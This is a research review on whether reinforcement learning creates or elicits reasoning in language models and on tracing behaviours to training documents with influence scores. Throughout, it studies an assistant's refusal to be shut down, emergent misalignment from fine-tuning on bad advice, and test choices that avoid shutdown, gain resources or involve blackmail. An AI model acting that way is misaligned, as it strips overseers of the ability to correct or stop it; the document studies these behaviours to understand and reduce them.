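*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after RLVR, across several model families, training algorithms and benchmarks. The trained models solved more problems when they had one attempt or a few, but the base models solved more when they had many (a higher pass@k at large k). To see how this can happen, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and the trained model always solves one and never the other. With one attempt, the average success rate is 10% for the base model and 50% for the trained model. With 50 attempts,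 it is over 99% for the base model and still 50% for the trained model.

A high pass@k can also come from guessing. If the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. The researchers therefore also examined the reasoning that led to the answers. They found that the base models could already sample the reasoning the trained models used, and concluded that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve.

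*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for individual problems. It examines 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, choosing the most probable token at every step both times. With 64 sampled answers per problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once. Most of these solutions were not rare, since a single sample was correct 23.5% of the time on average.

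Much of the improvement came from better formatting, though longer training also produced a modest gain in reasoning. The researchers identified a small set of internal features that the model needs for arithmetic. Strengthening these features in the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from reinforcement learning, so training did more than strengthen an existing arithmetic ability.

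These comparisons use models whose pretraining data is mostly unknown, so a solution that looks new might already have been in the corpus. *Echo Chamber* (2025) avoids this problem by pretraining models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on known mixtures of general mathematics and question-and-answer datasets. Reinforcement learning amplified one type of output from the mixture and suppressed the others. Training on grade-school problems also improved results on harder competition problems, so amplifying a type of output can help with problems outside the training set.

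If a model already has the ability, it should be possible to bring it out without changing the weights. *NeuReasoner* (2026) tests this by guiding each step of a model's reasoning without further training. In several domains, the guided models matched or outperformed the reasoning modes that developers add through post-training. Guidance worked less well for risk-taking and for adjusting behaviour to uncertainty, so the paper does not present it as a general substitute for post-training.

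There is also a theoretical reason to expect RLVR to amplify existing abilities. In its simplest form, it samples responses y, gives each a reward r(y), and changes the weights in the direction

average of r(y) ∇log p(y)

If every sampled response is wrong, all the rewards are zero and the weights don't change. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a formal proof that no algorithm in this family can make progress on a problem if the base model can't generate a correct answer. Very rare correct answers hardly help either. If one response in a million is correct, 1,000 samples have only a 0.1% chance of including a correct one.

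A model can overcome this limit by learning from easier problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR makes the model better at sub-tasks the base model can already solve, and that the model then combines them into chains of reasoning it could not produce before. For example, if a problem has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it would solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate to 90% per step, the model would solve the 20-step problem about 12% of the time.

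Whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether we consider each step or the whole solution. Each step became less than twice as reliable, which looks like elicitation, but the whole solution became over 100,000 times as probable. The two sides of the debate could both be right about such a case, but their experimental results would still conflict. The studies that report new abilities find a substantial increase in pass@k, whereas *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* finds that the base model has the higher pass@k when k is large.

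Training can also get past the limit by using text that the model did not write. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) adds such text to the model's context during reinforcement learning, and reports that this both sharpened and expanded the range of problems the model could solve. Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's solutions. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found that this, unlike RLVR, could introduce new reasoning patterns.

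*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a current consensus that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close a task is to the limit of the base model's competence. Reinforcement learning mostly improves selection where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near that limit. This seems a fair reading of the evidence, though most of the evidence comes from mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

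The selection premise is false as a claim about all post-training. Cook and colleagues taught models to run invented functions that they could not have learned before, and training on a stronger model's solutions can also add something new. The premise is much more plausible for the assistant's refusal to be shut down, which takes only a few sentences and no long chain of correct steps. A model trained on a great deal of science fiction can surely write that. It is unknown how often the assistant's base model would have refused, but sampling a few thousand replies from it would have given a direct estimate.

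### Following influence through fine-tuning

Grosse and colleagues used the tuned model's words to compute their scores, but not the tuned model itself. Ruis and colleagues took the query gradients from fine-tuned models, which follow instructions much better. But they ignored the fine-tuning data because earlier work had found that supervised fine-tuning mainly enhances existing capabilities. They therefore assumed that post-training selects among existing capabilities, so their results can't be evidence for it.

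Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, derived a score that follows a pretraining document's influence through fine-tuning. Write θ_pt for the pretrained weights and θ_ft for the fine-tuned ones. The derivation assumes that fine-tuning keeps the weights close to where they started:

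θ_ft = the θ that minimises L_ft(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ_pt‖²

L_ft is the average loss on the fine-tuning data, and α sets the strength of the pull towards the pretrained weights. If a little extra weight ε on a pretraining document moves θ_pt, then θ_ft has to move too. The same implicit differentiation as for an ordinary influence score gives

dθ_ft/dε = α (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ dθ_pt/dε

H_ft is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The shift in θ_pt is the one from the ordinary influence formula, so the chain rule gives

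score(z) = −∇f(θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L_pt(z, θ_pt)

Here L_pt is the pretraining loss, H_pt is its Hessian, and f is the log-probability of the tuned model's answer. The formula leaves out the leading α, which is the same for every document and so doesn't affect the ranking. In practice, Bao and colleagues replace both Hessians with damped Gauss-Newton matrices and approximate these with EK-FAC.

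The extra matrix describes how much of a document's effect survives fine-tuning. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature h, a share α / (h + α) of the shift in the pretrained weights survives. With α = 0.1, the whole shift survives where the fine-tuning loss is flat (h = 0), but only a tenth survives where h = 0.9. Fine-tuning thus overwrites the effects of pretraining documents in the directions that matter for the fine-tuning data. Ruis and colleagues in effect replaced this matrix with the identity, which amounts to assuming that shifts in every direction survive equally well.

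Fine-tuning usually has no such penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, so Bao and colleagues checked whether the assumption was reasonable for two pairs of models. The distance between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights was at most 8% of the length of the pretrained weight vector. The penalty would have added only 0.018 to a final fine-tuning loss of 1.61 for one pair, and 0.005 to a loss of 0.82 for the other.

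These figures show that the weights changed little, but not that fine-tuning reached the minimum of the modified objective. A small change in the weights can also change behaviour greatly. In the work on misalignment described below, researchers made models broadly harmful by training small adapters, which are low-rank changes added to the existing weights.

The researchers tested the score on BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters. They asked it questions such as "Where was X born?" and ranked sentences from a collection that labels which ones state each fact. No method came close to perfect, but with light damping, the multi-stage score found these sentences better than a score computed from the fine-tuned model alone, plain gradient dot products and BM25's word matching. With heavier damping, the gradient methods performed nearly the same.

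This test measures whether a method finds sentences that state a fact, which Chang and colleagues showed differs from finding sentences that influence the answer. The researchers confirmed that the model's pretraining data mentioned about 97% of the answers, but not that the model had trained on these particular sentences.

A document can influence a model's answer without stating it. In one case study, dolly-v2-3b, a model with about three billion parameters, answered China when asked where fortune cookies originated. The most influential Wikipedia article contradicts this answer, saying that fortune cookies are not a tradition in China and that bakers in Kyoto made something very similar in the 19th century. But the article also links fortune cookies with Chinese restaurants, and the model may have learned that association.

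The researchers had first narrowed the candidates to articles similar in meaning to the question, so a top result about fortune cookies is not surprising. The same filter would be a problem for the shutdown query, because it could exclude the scene of a man dying in a desert before the method scored it.

Bao and colleagues also provide some evidence on the attention layers that the two large studies left out. In a tiny language model, these layers held 25% of the parameters under study but accounted for only 14.5% of the influence. Leaving them out lowered the rank correlation with a slower reference method from 0.61 to 0.52. That loss is tolerable for finding broad patterns, but results from a model with about 1.6 million of these parameters are weak evidence about one with 52 billion.

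A multi-stage score still attributes the tuned model's response only to pretraining documents. The fine-tuning data enters the formula through H_ft, but individual fine-tuning examples receive no scores. To learn which fine-tuning examples made the model prefer a response, researchers have to score those examples too.

### Tracing misalignment to fine-tuning examples

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to investigate which fine-tuning examples cause it. They trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice, and trained other models on bad advice about cars or education. They then asked the models 44 questions on other topics, such as what they would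 do as ruler of the world, and had another language model rate the answers.

To score the examples, they needed a gradient that represents misalignment. They sampled ten answers to each question and weighted the gradient of each answer's log-probability by how far its rating was from the average for that question:

∇φ = sum of (sᵢ − s̄) ∇log p(yᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the rating of answer yᵢ and s̄ is the average rating. Aligned and misaligned answers contribute with opposite signs, so whatever they have in common, such as being in English or giving advice, largely cancels out. The score therefore directly measures what shifts the model's preference from one kind of answer to the other.

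The researchers checked the scores by removing examples and retraining, with 12 runs for each experiment. The results for career advice were as follows:

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All examples | about 45% |
| 20% removed at random | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% removed | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% removed | almost 55% |

The scores therefore predicted the direction of the change, unlike those in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, where deleting influential examples had unstable effects. Paulo and colleagues removed 20% of the data instead of 2.5%, trained only adapters, and compared good and bad answers to the same question, any of which might explain the different results.

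The researchers also divided the ranked examples into ten equal groups by influence and trained a model on each. Misalignment generally rose with the group's influence. Compared with training on a random group, the misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher after training on the top group and about 20 points lower after training on the bottom group.

Yet no small set of examples was necessary for the behaviour. Removing the most influential fifth of the data left most of the misalignment. Removing a random fifth had almost no effect, though it would have reduced the rate from 45% to 36% if every example contributed equally and the contributions added up. A random 5% of the data produced about as much misalignment as the full dataset. The examples are largely interchangeable, so a small set can be enough to cause the behaviour without explaining why the model trained on all of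 them behaves as it does.

The researchers also could not say what made some examples more influential. WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, labeled all the examples harmful, and removing those it rated most harmful did not significantly change the rate of misalignment. The researchers then had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the user. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence.

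The most influential examples also differed between models. When the researchers retrained the same model with a different random seed, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and sometimes negative for careers and education. It was not clearly higher for models from the same family than for models from different families. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores was usually less effective than using OLMo's own.

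Pretraining could be part of the reason. Paulo and colleagues cite a hypothesis that fine-tuning on bad advice reinforces a harmful persona the model learned earlier. If so, emergent misalignment is partly elicitation, and a fine-tuning example's effect depends on what the model has already learned about harmful characters. Scores for fine-tuning examples can't identify the documents it learned this from. To find them, researchers would have to score pretraining documents for their influence on the misaligned answers, as Grosse and colleagues did for the refusal to be shut down.

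## Explaining a behaviour by kinds of documents

If researchers scored pretraining documents for their influence on a misaligned answer, they might find thousands that each contribute a little. Readers would learn almost nothing from a list of these documents, but a description of what they have in common might help them understand the answer. For example, researchers might say that a model refuses to be shut down partly because its corpus contains many stories about computers that resist shutdown. This explanation is short and doesn't depend on any one story. Researchers could also explain the refusal by a feature inside the model, such as a direction in its activations (the numbers its layers compute for each token) that represents self-preservation.

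### What each explanation predicts

An explanation that fits any result isn't worth much, so each candidate needs an intervention that could refute it. For the assistant's refusal, the candidates compare as follows:

| Explanation | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A list: these ten passages | A model trained without the ten refuses much less often | The refusal rate hardly changes |
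| A kind: texts about AIs that resist humans | Removing all such texts lowers the refusal rate, and adding newly written ones raises it | Removing them has no more effect than removing the same amount of other text |
| A feature: a direction for self-preservation | Suppressing the direction in the finished model lowers the refusal rate | The model refuses as often as before |

Slope problems allow a similar test. If a model can calculate slopes because it trained on documents that show how, training without those documents should make it worse at slopes but not at linear equations. Ruis and colleagues found 20 such documents near the top of their rankings, in a sample of 5 million documents. At that rate, a corpus of a trillion tokens would contain about 8,000, so deleting only those 20 would leave nearly all of them in the training data.

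A feature explains how the finished model produces the refusal, while a kind of document explains where the tendency to refuse came from. A full account would need both, along with evidence that training on those documents produced the feature.

### A prediction for the shutdown query

Deleting the ten top-ranked passages, including the scene with Hal, should change the refusal rate little if thousands of others have the same theme. Grosse and colleagues did not test this prediction by retraining a model without the passages they found. If the ten passages scored 0.1 nats each and 10,000 others scored 0.005 each, for example, the ten would contribute 1 of the 51 nats, or about 2%.

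Deleting or adding all the documents on a theme could change the model's behaviour much more than deleting or adding one. Summing the documents' individual scores may even understate the effect of deleting them all, since each document has so little effect partly because the others are still there.

The prediction is less certain for this query than for most, because the influence is unusually concentrated in a few documents. With the reported exponent of 2.28, Newman's formula gives the top ten documents up to about 40% of the influence of the top 500. If deleting those ten halved the refusal rate, while deleting ten other stories about AI didn't change it, the short list would be a good explanation after all.

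Deleting a theme completely is also hard. In the fine-tuning experiments by Paulo and colleagues, training on a random 5% of the bad advice caused about as much misalignment as training on all of it. If pretraining works similarly, a filter that misses one story in twenty could leave most of the behaviour intact, and this would not refute the explanation.

### Pretraining with more or less text about AI

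In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to deleting the theme. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a late stage of pretraining with higher-quality data. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove discussion of AI in general and negative portrayals of intelligent non-humans, such as HAL 9000. The blocklist flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. They replaced this with repeats of other documents to keep the amount of data the same.

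Two more models were trained on unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. These documents describe an AI in a high-stakes situation and explain why it chose one action over another. The AI chooses the misaligned action in one set of documents and the aligned action in the other.

The test has 4,174 questions, each with two options. The misaligned option would serve many different goals, for instance by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The synthetic documents cover the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held out the other 1,503. The table shows the share of misaligned choices. The post-trained models also received an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

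| Pretraining data | Before post-training, covered | Before, held out | After post-training, covered | After, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Misaligned examples added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Aligned examples added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

Before post-training, removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices by about a third on the covered questions and by nearly half on the held-out ones. This is fairly direct evidence that this kind of document matters, and the researchers did not choose the kind by reading a list of influential documents. But the result doesn't show that stories about AIs resisting shutdown matter in particular, since the blocklist covered all sorts of writing about AI.

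The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position. The researchers averaged over both orders of the options, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. Some of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models could therefore come from answers chosen by position rather than content. The researchers also lacked the resources to repeat the training with different random seeds.

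Adding misaligned examples had a small effect before post-training, and none on the held-out questions. Adding aligned examples had by far the largest effect, but those documents closely resemble the test. The effect was much weaker when the researchers instead added fiction with well-behaved AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. They suggest that many of the tokens in stories go to plot and scenery, and that models of this size may not be able to generalise from low-stakes fiction to high-stakes decisions. The kind of document that worked is therefore closer to an account of what an AI chose in a situation like the one tested, and why, than to text about good AIs in general.

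The effect of filtering survived post-training but shrank from 14 percentage points to 6 on the covered questions. The effect of adding misaligned examples reversed, so the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. But when the researchers added misaligned examples only during midtraining, the rate of misaligned choices was 67% before post-training and 42% afterwards, well above the unfiltered model's rate both times. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

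Explaining a behaviour by kinds of documents therefore requires specifying when in training the documents appeared. Influence scores estimate a small adjustment to a finished model, which is more like adding documents late in training than adding them throughout. For the misaligned examples, the scores could easily have predicted an effect in the wrong direction.

### A larger model and more realistic tests

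OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a partial replication with a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained it on 230,000 of the synthetic documents, about 340 million tokens. One version used the aligned examples, another used the misaligned ones, and a third skipped the synthetic documents. The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and related questions, with no safety training.

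On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In most of the more realistic chat tests, the aligned and misaligned examples led to similar scores. The misaligned examples led to better results on a benchmark of concern for human well-being, and the aligned ones to better results in a scenario that gives the model an incentive to blackmail someone. In tests where the model acts as an agent, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

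Both sets of documents led to chat scores at least as good as those of the third version, which had no extra documents. OpenAI suggests that the documents may work by making alignment more salient to the model, however the AIs in them behave. If so, "text about AI alignment" would describe the influential documents better than "text about misaligned AIs". However, without a version trained on extra documents about something else, the experiment can't show whether the subject mattered or whether additional training on any subject would have had the same effect.

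*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) includes controls of this sort in a related experiment. It trains models on documents meant to prevent misbehaviour learned during reinforcement learning on one task from spreading to other situations. Three control sets of documents, labelled "Parity", "Golden Gate" and "Baking", did not reliably prevent this spread. The result therefore depended on the content of the documents, though it was also sensitive to their number.

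Pretraining documents can affect what a model learns from post-training, as well as the behaviour it starts from. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) trained models on synthetic documents that discuss a specification of how the model should behave, before alignment fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed.

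These results may not hold in more capable models. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* speculates that synthetic documents about aligned AIs could lead a model that is highly aware of its situation to distrust its creators. If so, a kind of document that improves behaviour in one model might worsen it in another.

### Adding and removing code

Code is a much older candidate for the kind of document behind a model's reasoning. Ruis and colleagues found that code was over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful documents for mathematical queries, so it remained unclear whether more code would help.

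In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this by varying the amount of code in pretraining. Compared with training on text alone, adding code produced relative improvements of up to 8.2% in natural-language reasoning and up to 4.2% in world knowledge. According to VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLM performance at non-coding tasks*, cost prevented the researchers from testing very large models, but they expected the findings to hold beyond the 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters they tested.

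In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion by separating pure code, which is standalone programs with comments and explanations removed, from code mixed with ordinary language, as on question-and-answer pages and in notebooks. They removed only the pure code from a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and increased everything else proportionally to keep the total amount of training the same.

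As expected, the models without pure code were worse at programming, but they were better at difficult mathematics. The researchers associate including pure code with an overall drop of 14.38% on mathematical benchmarks, though the effect on grade-school problems was small. The researchers think the benefits in earlier studies may have come partly from mixed documents, which those studies had counted as code.

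This fits the rankings from Ruis and colleagues fairly well. StackExchange, which combines code with explanations, was more than ten times as common near the top of the rankings as in the pretraining data, while other code was about twice as common. A JavaScript function for finding a line could still help a model calculate slopes, even if the average program does not.

The experiment measures the value of code relative to the text that replaced it. If pure code made up 20% of a corpus, removing it this way would increase every other domain by a quarter, including mathematics. The result therefore means only that other text was more useful for mathematical reasoning under the same budget, not that training on code harms it.

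Zhao and colleagues also tested a narrower kind of document, mathematical text with a clear structure that supports multi-step reasoning. They increased the share of these documents while keeping the total amount of mathematics the same. Results on difficult mathematics improved substantially, and programming scores fell by only about 1%. This experiment is more relevant to the claim that models learn reasoning from demonstrated procedures than any experiment on code as a whole.

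The choice of test matters too. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares models whose pretraining data contained 25%, 35% or 45% code. Among models with a billion parameters, more code was associated with lower accuracy on two tests of everyday physical situations (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77), but higher accuracy on a test of social situations (0.51). All three are usually classed as tests of common sense. Three proportions are too few for a precise correlation, but the results are a reason to avoid claims such as "code improves reasoning" that don't specify the code or the task.

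### Documents that help form part of a model

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* connects kinds of documents with features inside the model. Instead of the log-probability of a completion, it scores documents by their effect on how well one part of the model does its job:

score(z) = −∇f(θ_part)ᵀ H_part⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_part)

Here θ_part contains only that part's parameters, H_part is the curvature for those parameters, and f measures the part's performance. The main experiments are on induction heads, which copy earlier text.

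The researchers used four open models from the Pythia family, with 14 to 160 million parameters. They scored all the training data from the period in which the heads form. This partly avoids a problem with scores computed on a finished model, which can miss the data that built a circuit. They then repeated that period of training, changing at most 10% of the documents. Leaving out the most influential documents delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random documents had no such effect.

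Even so, the heads eventually reached similar strength in both cases. They also continued to develop when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the documents during the period. The paper concludes that the heads are a "collective property" of the training data, and that the influential documents mainly affect how quickly they form. Yet the top 10% of documents held up to half of the total positive influence, so documents can have a large share of the influence on a behaviour without the behaviour depending on them. This is a further reason to doubt explaining a behaviour by listing influential documents.

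The top documents were highly repetitive and included XML files, LaTeX, database entries and strings of meaningless repeated letters. To test whether this repetition was responsible, the researchers gave the top 2,000 documents to another language model, which described their structure and wrote programs to generate new documents with the same structure. Adding the generated documents raised the heads' scores by 10% to 16% across the four model sizes. Patterns found with the smallest model helped the largest model more than patterns found with the largest model did.

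This is stronger evidence for a kind of document than a reader's description of the top documents, because the new documents share the pattern but not the original text. But the description didn't capture everything. When the researchers added 100,000 documents to the smallest model's training data, the original ones worked better than the generated ones, perhaps because they were more varied. The researchers also scored documents for models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but retraining them was too expensive. Copying repeated text is also a much simpler behaviour than refusing to be shut down.

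*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) scores documents by their effect on a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept, such as "evil", rather than by their effect on one particular answer. Retraining models with 7 to 8 billion parameters without the highest-scoring fine-tuning examples substantially weakened the unwanted trait.

### Kinds named after reading the documents

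The main objection to explaining behaviour by kinds of documents is that we may choose the kind after seeing the documents, to fit them. A reader who has seen the top 20 documents can nearly always find a description that covers most of them. For the shutdown query, "a desire to keep living" connects Hal with the man dying in the desert. But "AIs that behave like people" covers more of the list, and "emotional scenes with dialogue" might fit equally well. We can't tell from the rankings alone which description is right.

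Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, put it similarly, writing that "a readable label only proposes a hypothesis". Shared words, a common source or the structure of a text could all produce the same scores. They separate five questions that need different evidence:

| Question | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Influence estimates for a stated change to the data |
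| What might explain the contribution? | Reading the documents and comparing rival descriptions |
| Does the explanation predict new cases? | Predictions tested on data not used to form it |
| Does changing the data help? | A controlled change, with side effects measured |
| How does the data affect the model's computation? | A separately tested account of the mechanism |

Their main example is an earlier study of toxic text in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores did not separate toxic passages from common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers corrected for this and suppressed only about 2% of the tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of 4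 to 10. Someone who tried only the first deletion might have concluded that toxic text was not the cause.

To answer this objection, researchers could define the kind of document first, have a classifier apply the definition to documents that no one has ranked, and predict which will score highly for new shutdown requests in different words. Accurate predictions would show that the description wasn't merely fitted to one list, but the documents could still share some other property that explains their scores. Researchers would then need an intervention to tell the rival descriptions apart.

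For the shutdown query, researchers could train one model without stories about AIs that want to survive, another without stories about people who want to survive, and a third without stories about AIs that don't. Each deletion should remove the same amount of text. If removing the stories about people also lowers the refusal rate, the desire to survive matters even in stories without an AI. If removing the stories about AIs that don't want to survive lowers it instead, those stories may mainly teach the model to speak as a computer. A fall only in the first model would mean that the combination of an AI and a desire to survive matters. The researchers should also measure how often each model agrees to be shut down, since a model trained without stories about talking computers might just give a confused answer.

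Matlin and colleagues go further and argue that attribution should be judged by its use in pretraining decisions. A ranking of documents is useful only for the training run it came from, but a property such as "shows each step of a calculation" can be used to filter new data. Their proposed test compares filters based on attribution with filters that need less computation, using new corpora and counting the computation used to find the property towards the budget. They accept that their position fails if the other filters perform equally well. They report no new experiments, so the question remains open.

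This is a good test of whether attribution is worth the compute, but a poor test of whether an explanation is true. As Matlin and colleagues acknowledge, a model may gain little from more training on the documents it originally learned something from. A simple filter could also select much the same documents as a correct explanation while using less compute, and a filter can improve a model for reasons unrelated to the explanation behind it. The deletions above would be more useful for understanding a refusal than a better benchmark score.

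### Tests that open models allow

The two main influence studies used proprietary pretraining data, so other researchers can't count the documents of a given kind, delete them or restart training from an earlier checkpoint. Open corpora and checkpoints make all of this possible. Researchers studying induction heads relied on them to replay Pythia's training with the same documents in the same order, changing only the ones they wanted to test.

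Tice and colleagues have released their models, filtered corpora and synthetic documents, which would allow a first test of the shutdown explanation without any new pretraining. Researchers could give the unfiltered and filtered models the same shutdown request, compare the refusal rates, and score documents for the refusal on both models. If the explanation is right, the blocklist should have caught most of the unfiltered model's top documents, and the filtered model should refuse less often. Among the filtered model's top documents, scenes like the one in the desert might replace the missing stories about AI.

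Adding a kind of document takes much less compute than deleting one. Each full training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, but Tice and colleagues also added aligned examples to a finished base model in a final billion tokens of training, about 0.2% of the total. Misaligned choices on the covered questions fell to 0.9%, lower than when the examples appeared throughout training. Deleting a kind requires a full training run, because leaving a story out of later training doesn't return a model to its state before it trained on that story.

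A negative result from a model with 7 billion parameters would still be hard to interpret, because stories about AI might not yet influence a model of that size much. Grosse and colleagues found such stories at the top of the shutdown query's list for their largest model, but not for their smallest. Deleting the stories could therefore have little effect at 7 billion parameters but change the behaviour of a larger model.
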